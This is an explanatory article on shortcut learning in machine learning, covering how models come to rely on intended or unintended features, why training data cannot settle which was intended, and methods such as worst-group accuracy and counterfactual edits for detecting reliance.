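# Intended and unintended feature reliance in machine learning models

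## Features, reliance and the intended solution

Feature reliance is the dependence of a machine learning model's output on properties of its input. A model that recognises cows in photographs may respond to the animal's outline, the texture of its hide, the grass under it, or some mixture of these, but its designers usually want it to use only some of them. Reliance on a property is intended if the designers want the model to use it, and unintended otherwise. The distinction matters because two models that rely on different properties can score equally well on developers' usual tests and then behave very differently in use. Most of the standard examples come from image recognition, but the same problem arises in agents that learn by reward and in language models trained on people's preferences between answers, where a longer answer may be preferred regardless of its quality.

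### Models, features and tests

A classifier is a model that assigns each input a label from a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label a photograph "cow". Developers collect examples that people have already labelled, rather than writing a rule for choosing the label. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels.

A feature is any property of the input that a model can detect and use, such as an object's shape or the number of words in an answer. Context is everything in the input apart from the thing to be classified or judged. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used a few holiday-style pictures to show that context can affect the labels a commercial image-recognition service returns. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an Alpine pasture. For cows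 on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

A model relies on a feature when changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes the model's output. Researchers can rarely change just one feature of a photograph, so they approximate it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on images whose fine texture they had smoothed away. The model kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they instead cut the images into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape, it kept 28%. By this measure, the model relied on local shape far more than on texture.

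The training distribution is the population of examples from which developers draw the training data. A held-out test uses fresh examples from that same population, and an out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ from it in some systematic way. The main experiment of Beery and colleagues has all three. They used pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at 20 places in the American Southwest, and trained a classifier on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days. The held-out test used pictures from the same ten cameras on odd-numbered days, and the classifier got 19.06% of them wrong. The out-of-distribution test used pictures from nine cameras not used in training, in the same region and with a similar mix of species, and the classifier got 41.04% of them wrong.

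A gap like this is a sign that something the model relied on has changed, but it does not show which feature. Scenery is an obvious candidate. When the researchers trained and tested on images cropped to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery, the error rates fell to 8.14% at the old locations and 19.56% at the new ones. The rate at the new locations was still more than twice as high. The remaining gap could come from background left inside the box, or from lighting and camera type, which also vary between locations. Identifying the responsible feature requires data in which researchers control the features.

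### The star-and-moon experiment

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy dataset in which each picture contains either a star or a moon. A small neural network had to learn to tell which. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. The network had three fully connected layers, meaning every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before.

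The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement. The researchers then tested it on pictures in which position no longer correlated with category, and its performance fell to chance. The network had learned to classify the objects by position. If it had relied on shape, it would have performed as well as before, because the stars and moons still had the same shapes.

Location is not an especially simple rule here, because the network had to combine an object's vertical and horizontal positions to identify it; neither was informative alone. A rule that is easy for a network to learn may not be easy for a person, and which rules are easy depends on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over the image, could not have relied on location in this way.

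Nor was location the only alternative to shape. The moons were smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels would have worked as well. Three of the paper's authors put the moral bluntly in a version for general readers, The Gradient's *Shortcuts*: location and shape are both valid solutions given the training setup, and there is no reason to expect the network to prefer the one that people prefer. (Far more than three rules fit any real dataset.)

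The paper sorts such rules into four nested sets.

1. The outermost set holds every possible decision rule, including useless ones. "Answer 'star' whenever there is a white pixel" belongs here and no further in, because moons have white pixels too.
2. Within it lie the rules that fit the training data. Some of these fit nothing else. A table that stores each training picture with its label would be perfect in training and helpless on a new picture, which is the extreme case of what statisticians call overfitting.
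3. Within that set lie the rules that also pass the ordinary held-out test. Shape, location and pixel-counting are all in here together.
4. The innermost set is the intended solution, which goes on working as its designers want when the test departs from the training distribution.

A rule that reaches the third set and not the fourth is what the paper calls a shortcut.

Labelled data settle the outer boundaries, since anyone can check whether a rule fits the training pictures and whether it also works on new ones. The boundary around the intended solution depends on which out-of-distribution test someone chooses to run. Randomising the size of the objects rules out the pixel-counter but not the location rule. Randomising their position rules out the location rule, but this is a fair test only if position was never supposed to matter. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended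 rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations about it. They also hold that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people resort to learning from examples. One of their conditions for a good out-of-distribution test is a well-defined intended solution, so someone has to decide what is intended before designing the test.

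Suppose the same pictures had come from an engineer who wanted to know which pair of opposite corners an object occupied, and who used stars and moons as convenient markers. The training images and labels would be the same, but the network's rule would be right and a network that had learned shape would have failed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes a similar observation about a standard dataset of landbirds and waterbirds. The water behind the birds is a distraction if the task is to classify them by their own characteristics, but it is the relevant feature if the task is to classify them by habitat, in which case the birds' characteristics are the distraction.

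### Rats, paint and a horse

Psychologists observed reliance on unintended features in animals long before neural networks existed. In an experiment that Geirhos and colleagues recount, rats learned to navigate a maze, apparently by using subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Comparative psychologists, who study the mental abilities of different species, call this unintended cue learning.

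The paper's source for the rat story is a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which he confirmed by email in 2019, so the story is better taken as an illustration than as a documented finding. The horse Clever Hans is the more famous case. Hans seemed to understand people's questions, but careful examination showed that he was reading the questioners' faces and could not answer when he did not see them. Machine learning researchers borrowed his name for models that do something similar.

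The maze experiment rewarded the rats for choosing correctly, and smell worked as well for that as sight would have. The mistake was to infer from their success that they could see colours. Geirhos and colleagues want machine learning to adopt a version of Morgan's Canon, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's 1903 rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one is enough. In their version, nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its results. This limits what people can conclude from a good score, but it is not evidence that the model lacks the ability. Geirhos and colleagues say that neural networks can acquire such abilities.

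### Whether a feature predicts, whether a model relies on it, and whether it should

People often conflate three questions when they discuss unintended features: whether a feature predicts the label, whether the model relies on it, and whether the model should rely on it. Answering one does not answer the others.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, so the hospital an image came from helps predict its label. When the researchers ranked the pooled images by hospital alone, they got an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly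 chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

That is a fact about the data, whereas evidence about reliance has to come from the model's behaviour. A network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on held-out images from the two together, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where knowing the hospital is no help. It scored 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana. Zech and colleagues then built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but split the cases differently between the two hospitals. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. With a rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because they are based on only 39 cases of pneumonia. Still, the networks' behaviour changed with how well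 the hospital predicted the disease, which is good evidence that they relied on the hospital.

People usually tell the story with a different detail, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write that pneumonia models rely on these tokens. The original evidence is weaker, because the heatmaps that highlighted the token came from another network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. The heatmaps show that a network can detect the token and that the token indicates the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model used it. That model could also have identified the hospital from other parts of the image. In a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the image regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

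Whether a model should rely on a feature depends on what the model is for. A tool meant to find pneumonia in patients' lungs at any hospital should not rely on which hospital an X-ray came from. But a feature can predict the diagnosis at every hospital and still be the wrong one to rely on. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, by inserting a chest tube, so tubes appear in many X-rays with that diagnosis. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that detected tubes might miss the patients who most need the diagnosis, those in an emergency department who have not yet had a tube inserted.

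It can also be right for a model to rely on a feature labelled a "shortcut". In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated artificial datasets with two correlated features, a "core" one that predicted the label better and a "shortcut" one that was easier to extract from the input. The statistically best classifier for such data makes some use of both, so they score a model by its excess, the model's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it. Some of their networks relied on the easier feature even where it was the worse predictor, so one cannot infer reliance from predictive power either. But their benchmark is the best classifier for one particular distribution, and a designer may have reasons to want a different classifier. Researchers defend several standards for judging which features a model should rely on.

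### Unsettled words

The literature has no agreed names for these concepts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call the field "terminologically fractured", with communities that pursue the same goal but mostly cite their own members. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says that researchers use the terms in its title informally and without precise definitions.

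Some of the disagreement is about what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon's phase drives both, so the correlation is spurious in this sense, but it is stable enough to help predict the tides. Only 12 of the 287 machine learning papers that Bell and Wang classified explained spuriousness in causal terms. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a spurious correlation can be perfect. The star-and-moon pictures support this objection, since location predicted the label every time within the training set.

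"Shortcut" is often a synonym for "spurious", although Hermann and colleagues note that people tend to use "spurious" for artifacts of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" for whatever a model picks up easily. "Core" sometimes means the features that define a category and sometimes, as in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, just the more predictive feature. Delzer and Bender prefer the term "causally relevant" features.

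An *intended feature* is one that the designers want the output to depend on, and an *unintended feature* is one that they do not. Papers also call intended features "core" or "causal", and usually call unintended features "spurious" or "shortcut". The terms *intended* and *unintended* are plainer, and they make the disputed element, the designers' intent, explicit. The other four words are best kept for reporting what a particular paper claims. Calling a feature unintended leaves open whether it predicts the label, whether it causes anything, and whether any model relies on it.

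## Why training data cannot show which feature was intended

The star-and-moon network learned to classify pictures by location, although its designers intended it to use shape. Both features predicted the correct label in every training picture. The same can happen whenever two features predict the same labels throughout the training data.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose every training photograph labelled "cow" contains both a cow's outline and grass, and all other training photographs contain neither. Each feature is either present or absent, so there are four kinds of input, but only two occur in training. A rule that fits the data must label those two correctly but can give either answer on the other two, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit perfectly.

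| Outline | Grass | In training? | "Outline" rule | "Grass" rule | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| no | no | yes | not cow | not cow | not cow | not cow |
| yes | no | never | cow | not cow | not cow | cow |
| no | yes | never | not cow | cow | not cow | cow |

If k binary features always agree in the training data, the data contain only two of the 2^k possible kinds of input. A rule can assign either label to each of the others, so 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit the data perfectly. That is 64 rules for three features, 16,384 for four and 1,073,741,824 for five.

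More photographs of the same kind eliminate none of these rules, because the rules give the same answers on all of them. An ordinary held-out test cannot distinguish the rules for the same reason. But a single photograph of a cow on a beach, labelled "cow", eliminates the "grass" and "both" rules. Each labelled example of a new kind of input halves the number of remaining rules, so with five features it would take 30 such labels to leave only one.

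A learner that treated all the fitting rules as equally good could not choose between them. For a cow on a beach, two of the four rules output "cow" and two output "not cow", and the same tie occurs for every unseen kind of input, however many features there are. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning therefore requires bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts that he meant any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their consistency with the training examples. Researchers now call this inductive bias. It is not a fault, since a learner without it could only repeat what it had already seen. Whether a learner picks the intended rule depends on whether its bias happens to favour that rule.

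### Goodman's emeralds

Philosophers call a version of this problem the new riddle of induction, which Nelson Goodman set out in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman defines the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two generalisations give different predictions for emeralds first examined after t.

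Goodman argued that "grue" seems contrived, with a date hidden in its definition, only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". The matching word "bleen" applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in it. The form of the two hypotheses therefore does not show which is simpler. Goodman instead favored "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions.

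Entrenchment depends on how speakers have used a word, not on the emeralds themselves, and a neural network does not automatically inherit it. How simple a feature is for a network depends on the network's architecture and on how the feature appears in its input, much as what is simple for Goodman's speakers depends on their vocabulary. However, anyone can wait until t and look at an emerald, while observing cows cannot show whether a designer wanted a cow detector or a pasture detector.

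### Predictive features and available features

Researchers can at least measure which features a network is biased toward. Hermann and colleagues use artificial datasets that pair a "core" feature with a "shortcut" feature that is easier to extract. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Earlier work tended to conflate the two.

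Each feature in their datasets is a single number that tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that the number's sign matches the label. They fixed predictivity at 0.9 for the core feature and varied it between 0.5 and 0.9 for the shortcut feature. To build an input, they multiplied each number by an amplification factor and by that feature's own random direction, a vector of 100 values, then added the two resulting vectors. Raising a feature's amplification makes it more available without changing its predictivity.

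After training, the network classified 900 combinations of the two features on an even grid, including many in which the features disagree. Reliance is how closely the network's answers follow the sign of the shortcut feature, minus how closely they follow the sign of the core feature. It runs from −1 for a network that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the statistically best classifier.

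When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was the worse predictor. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias.

Linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs no matter how many layers they have, showed little bias. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear bias, both with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, and with the smoother Tanh units.

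Hermann and colleagues support this with a proof about very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger *aμ*. Here *a* is the amplification, and *μ*, which rises with predictivity, is the distance of the feature's class average from zero. The ReLU network is therefore more sensitive to a feature with half the other's *μ* if that feature's amplification is more than twice as large. The proof assumes little noise and replaces the exact ReLU formula with an approximation. The difference in sensitivity also appears only in a ninth derivative, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

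The effect appears in images as well as in lists of numbers. When the researchers drew the features as a coloured circle and a coloured square, an image classifier tended to rely on whichever shape covered more pixels. In composite pictures of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made a network more accurate on birds whose background suggested the wrong label. Backgrounds usually fill more of a picture than the object does, which may help explain why they cause so much trouble.

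"Available" still partly means whatever networks learn easily. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists rival definitions of a simple feature: it needs few straight segments in the decision boundary, varies slowly across inputs, can be learned by a model with few parameters, is easy to read off an untrained network, or has a short description. Paren expects these definitions to agree in most ordinary cases, and avoids choosing among them by using features with adjustable difficulty. Each feature is a string of bits, and the answer is whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd number of ones, which is harder to learn for longer strings.

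The bias also differed between architectures. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, coped better with noisy features than plain layered networks did, but they had trouble learning complex features even when those predicted the label well. Plain networks showed the opposite pattern and improved steadily with more data. The comparison is imperfect because Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. For language models in general, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that a familiar phrase or template can be enough to predict the next word, so training loss can fall without the model learning features tied to meaning or reasoning. Low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned those features.

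### Which feature the network learns first

The counting argument relies on the features agreeing on every training example. Real datasets usually contain exceptions, such as the occasional cow on a beach, and even one exception means the unintended feature does not perfectly predict the labels. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a network can still learn the unintended rule.

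Each input is a string of d values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, and neither value alone carries any information about the label. Location in the star-and-moon pictures had the same form. The third value is the unintended feature, and it matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining values are random noise. A network that predicts the label from the third value alone gets every exception wrong, whereas one that learns XOR gets every example right.

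The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error on a fresh batch of examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide its training into phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. Each hidden unit's weight on the third value comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight, after which the two reinforce each other.
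- **Phase Ib** is a period of exponential growth in the weights on the third value. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but the push that starts them off is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase the network's answers on typical inputs simply follow the third value.
- **Phase II** takes up most of training. Gradient descent gives little weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently, and by now that means nearly all of them. Growth in the unintended feature slows, but the XOR weights suffer more, because the large weights on the third value suppress their growth exponentially.

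The main theorem covers the case the paper calls maximal correlation, where λ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer. Accuracy then tends to 1 on the majority of examples and to 0 on the exceptions. The network reaches this state after about as many training steps as it would have needed to learn XOR if the third value had been uninformative.

This result describes the network at a particular stopping point, and the network may still learn XOR with more training. If λ stays fixed, the growth of the unintended feature eventually reverses and the suppression weakens. In simulations with 100 values per input and a large enough λ, several hidden units picked up XOR after about 500 steps. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they analyse an idealised single unit whose XOR weights grow at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40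 when one example in ten is an exception and 0.09 when one in a hundred is. So exceptions in the training data do carry information about the intended rule, but if they are rare, a network may need much longer training to use it.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) shows that a network is not guaranteed to learn the unintended feature before the intended one. Just Train Twice, a well-known method, relies on that order. It stops the first round of training early and gives extra weight in a second round to the examples the network got wrong. If the network has learned the unintended feature first, these are the exceptions, where that feature points to the wrong answer.

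The experiments used two families of features. In a parity feature, the answer depends on the product of several values, and no smaller group of those values gives any information about it. With a 4-value unintended parity and a 10-value intended one, the network learned the unintended feature first, and Just Train Twice found the exceptions. In a staircase feature, the answer combines a single value, a product of two, a product of three and so on, so learning each step helps with the next. With staircases of 7 and 14 steps, the network learned parts of both features at the same time. The overlap between the examples Just Train Twice flagged and the real exceptions (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) never reached 0.5, and giving the flagged examples more weight did not improve accuracy on the worst group.

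Qiu and colleagues think staircases are the better model of real data because its features also tend to build on one another. They add that the usual benchmarks pair a hard intended feature with a much simpler unintended one. If they are right, success on those benchmarks overstates how widely such methods work. They also found, consistent with LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, that separate groups of units learned the two features and that the unintended one often survived after the network had fully learned the intended one.

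### Equal scores, different rules

The rule that inductive bias selects can depend on details that nobody thinks of as decisions, so designers cannot count on discovering it once and planning around it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could learn to accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or only those that were also properly nested. Each of the million training strings satisfied both conditions or neither. The researchers kept strings such as ")(", which satisfy only the counting condition, for the out-of-distribution test.

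All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in the training data. On the new strings, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. One-layer models never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples). Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushed two-layer models towards nesting and three-layer models towards counting. Weight decay is supposed to favour simpler solutions, so it seems no single rule was the simplest for all the models.

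On the new strings, a few one-layer models relied only on the first symbol. They did not use this rule on the training data, where it would have failed. Li and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the rule early in training and then learned to suppress it on familiar inputs. A list of sensible rules that fit the training data would not have included this behaviour.

Small language models trained on English questions show a similar split. To turn "the bird that can sing will fly" into a question, a speaker moves "will", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A model that has seen only simpler sentences might instead learn to move whichever auxiliary comes first. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that every model whose training stabilized applied only one of these two rules, and that the mix of training sentences determined how likely each rule was. With some mixes, which rule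 a model learned depended on the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found the same two clusters across 80 seeds, so almost no individual model might score near the average.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known demonstration on practical systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. One of their examples uses a simple epidemic model rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. Both pairs fit the early case numbers equally well, but about 30% of the population is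 infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5% with the second.

For neural networks, the researchers retrained the same model many times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed. They checked that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. If the data forced the model to learn a bad rule, every copy should fail in the same way, so differences between copies mean that the data did not determine which rule the model learned.

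Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's standard score did little to predict how well it would do on these images. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more in performance on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. One hundred versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge how similar two sentences are, all scored between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations for different professions and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

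The last of these results comes closest to showing different reliance on an identifiable feature. In the pixelation test, however, every copy lost more than 50 points and the copies differed from one another by only a few, so most of the failure was shared. Seeds explain the differences, but the shared drop must come from the data, architecture and training method the copies had in common. D'Amour and colleagues accept that data can also favour the wrong rule outright, as with a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink reflected knowledge that was not in the image, so the most accurate model for that dataset would use it.

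Seeds may also matter less as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained from different seeds drift apart and then become more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do. This convergence would make larger models more predictable, but it would not show that they rely on the intended feature, because models trained from different seeds can all rely on the same unintended one, such as grass in the background of an image.

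### What the labels leave out

A designer who wants a pasture detector can use the same training set as one who wants a cow detector. With the same settings and seed, both get the same model. Whatever that model outputs for a photograph of a cow on a beach will be wrong for one of them, because the photograph shows a cow but no pasture. A better optimiser or a larger network does not change this.

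Two designers can supply the same labels while intending different features, so telling their intentions apart requires information beyond those labels. New labels can provide it. Someone who adds a photo of a cow on a beach and labels it "cow" has decided that grass should not matter, whereas a designer who wanted to detect pasture would have labelled it differently. A designer can also state which features to ignore, or choose an architecture that cannot use some of them. A network's inductive bias may happen to favour the intended rule without any such help, but the training set and the ordinary test score would look the same if it did not. The designer can find out only by testing the model on examples where the features predict different labels.

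## How to find out which features a model relies on

A designer who suspects that a cow detector relies on grass can test the detector on images of cows without grass. The hard parts are thinking of grass and changing it without changing much else. Investigators usually list candidate features, screen them on data they already have, edit the suspicious ones, and confirm that the edits change the model's output. They can do this before anyone decides whether the model should use the feature.

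### Listing candidates

Some candidate features come from knowing how the data was collected, as with the hospitals in the pneumonia study. Software can suggest others. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated procedure for text classifiers. A language model receives unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never" or "no" in a sentence. Because the code runs on any example, every later step uses the same definition of the feature. The procedure misses topic and style, which are hard to express in a line of code.

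In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They masked short pieces of each clip to find the ones that most affected the classifier's output. Six audio-language models then described those pieces, and another language model combined the descriptions into a few concepts per class.

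A separate test compared each classifier's performance on clips with and without the accompanying sound. Performance fell significantly without the sound for four of the five pairs. The accompanying sound appeared in the concept lists for three of those four. For the fourth, birds recorded with wind, the lists contained only "continuous sound". For dogs recorded with clocks, performance did not fall, and clocks did not appear in any list. The lists were useful for identifying features the classifiers might rely on, but the test with and without the sound was needed to show that they did.

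### Comparing groups

The easiest first check is to group the test examples by label and by whether the candidate feature is present, then compute the model's accuracy in each group. The lowest of these accuracies is called worst-group accuracy.

Suppose 95% of test photographs show an animal against its usual background, and a model classifies 98% of them correctly. The other 5% show an animal against an unusual background, and the model gets 40% of those right. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. A model that scored 93% on both groups would have a lower average accuracy.

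The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be large in practice. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds onto land and water backgrounds, with most birds on the matching background. A standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images but only 60.0% in the worst group. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and gender was the candidate feature, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Both networks had classified at least 99.9% of the worst group correctly in training, so the gap was not visible in the training scores.

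In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) varied how often the training images broke the usual pairing of bird and background. They then tested each network on the same birds against both backgrounds.

| Unusual pairings in training | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
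| 50% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

In the top row, the worst group's accuracy is only 83%, even though the background makes almost no difference, because waterbirds were harder for this network to classify. A low worst-group accuracy is therefore a reason to investigate, but the difference in accuracy between two groups that contain the same birds is better evidence of reliance. With 5% unusual pairings, moving the waterbirds from water to land lowered the network's accuracy by 45 percentage points. Even in the bottom row, it classified some unusual pairings correctly, whereas a network that used only the background would have got them all wrong.

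### Editing one feature

Sometimes a dataset has no examples of a group. Le and colleagues also used photographs of skin lesions, in which a coloured patch appears beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. To test malignant lesions with patches, they had to add the patches to the images. Their network recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% with one.

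A counterfactual edit is a copy of an input with one feature changed and everything else kept the same. This method comes closest to the definition of reliance, because each input is compared with its own edited copy. Researchers make similar edits to the backgrounds of photographs in the ImageNet-9 dataset, and to cues that might make an agent pick the wrong tool.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used such edits to calculate a "spurious score". In one task, a model estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers added a hospital tag to the training images of one class, pre-puberty, so that the tag predicted the class. They then added the tag to untagged images that the model did not classify as pre-puberty. The score is the proportion of these images that the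 model reclassified as pre-puberty.

Suppose a model classifies 200 of 1,000 untagged X-rays as pre-puberty. The investigator sets those aside, because adding a tag could not move them into a class they are already in. If adding the tag switches 720 of the other 800 to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for a signal they had planted, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The score counts only changes in the predicted class, so a tag that raised the probability of pre-puberty from 10% to 40% on every image could leave it at zero.

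### From correlation to confirmed reliance

UNMASK combines the steps. Its main task is natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Ravuru and Srivastava trained two widely used language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on this task and then tested them.

Their language model generated 625 candidate patterns. Removing duplicates, repairing faulty code and merging patterns that matched the same examples left 172. The researchers then looked for patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part, and kept the ten best. They measured the association with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of the label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. A value of 1 means no association. For negation words in the second sentence and the label "contradiction",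 the odds ratio was 2.86.

An odds ratio describes the data, so the next step looks at the model's answers. The informative examples are those where the cue is present but the label contradicts it, such as sentence pairs with a negation word that are not contradictions. A model that relies on negation should call too many of these contradictions. Ravuru and Srivastava compared that rate with the rate for examples without the cue, using a two-proportion test:

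z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples, and p is the rate for the two groups combined. Suppose a model wrongly answers "contradiction" for 90 of 1,000 pairs with a negation word and for 100 of 2,000 pairs without one. The rates are 9% and 5%, and z is about 4.2, well above the usual one-sided cut-off of 1.64.

The excess could still have another cause. For example, sentences with negation may just be harder. All ten patterns passed this screen for both models.

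The final check was a counterfactual edit. GPT-4o made a minimal change that removed the pattern but preserved the relation between the sentences. The researchers ran the pattern's code to verify the removal and had a different language model check the relation. They counted a pattern as confirmed if the edit significantly lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label, by more than a set minimum. They confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. Five of the ten show the range:

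| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | yes | yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none", in the two sentences | contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | yes | no |
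| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | no | no |

The strongest correlation in the data was the only one that the researchers could not confirm either model relied on. They take this as evidence that a high odds ratio does not guarantee reliance, which is right in general, but this pattern is a weak example. Its average fall of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 for negation, which passed. It also occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which may be too few to establish an effect. RoBERTa provides better evidence, because its effects were below 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT used.

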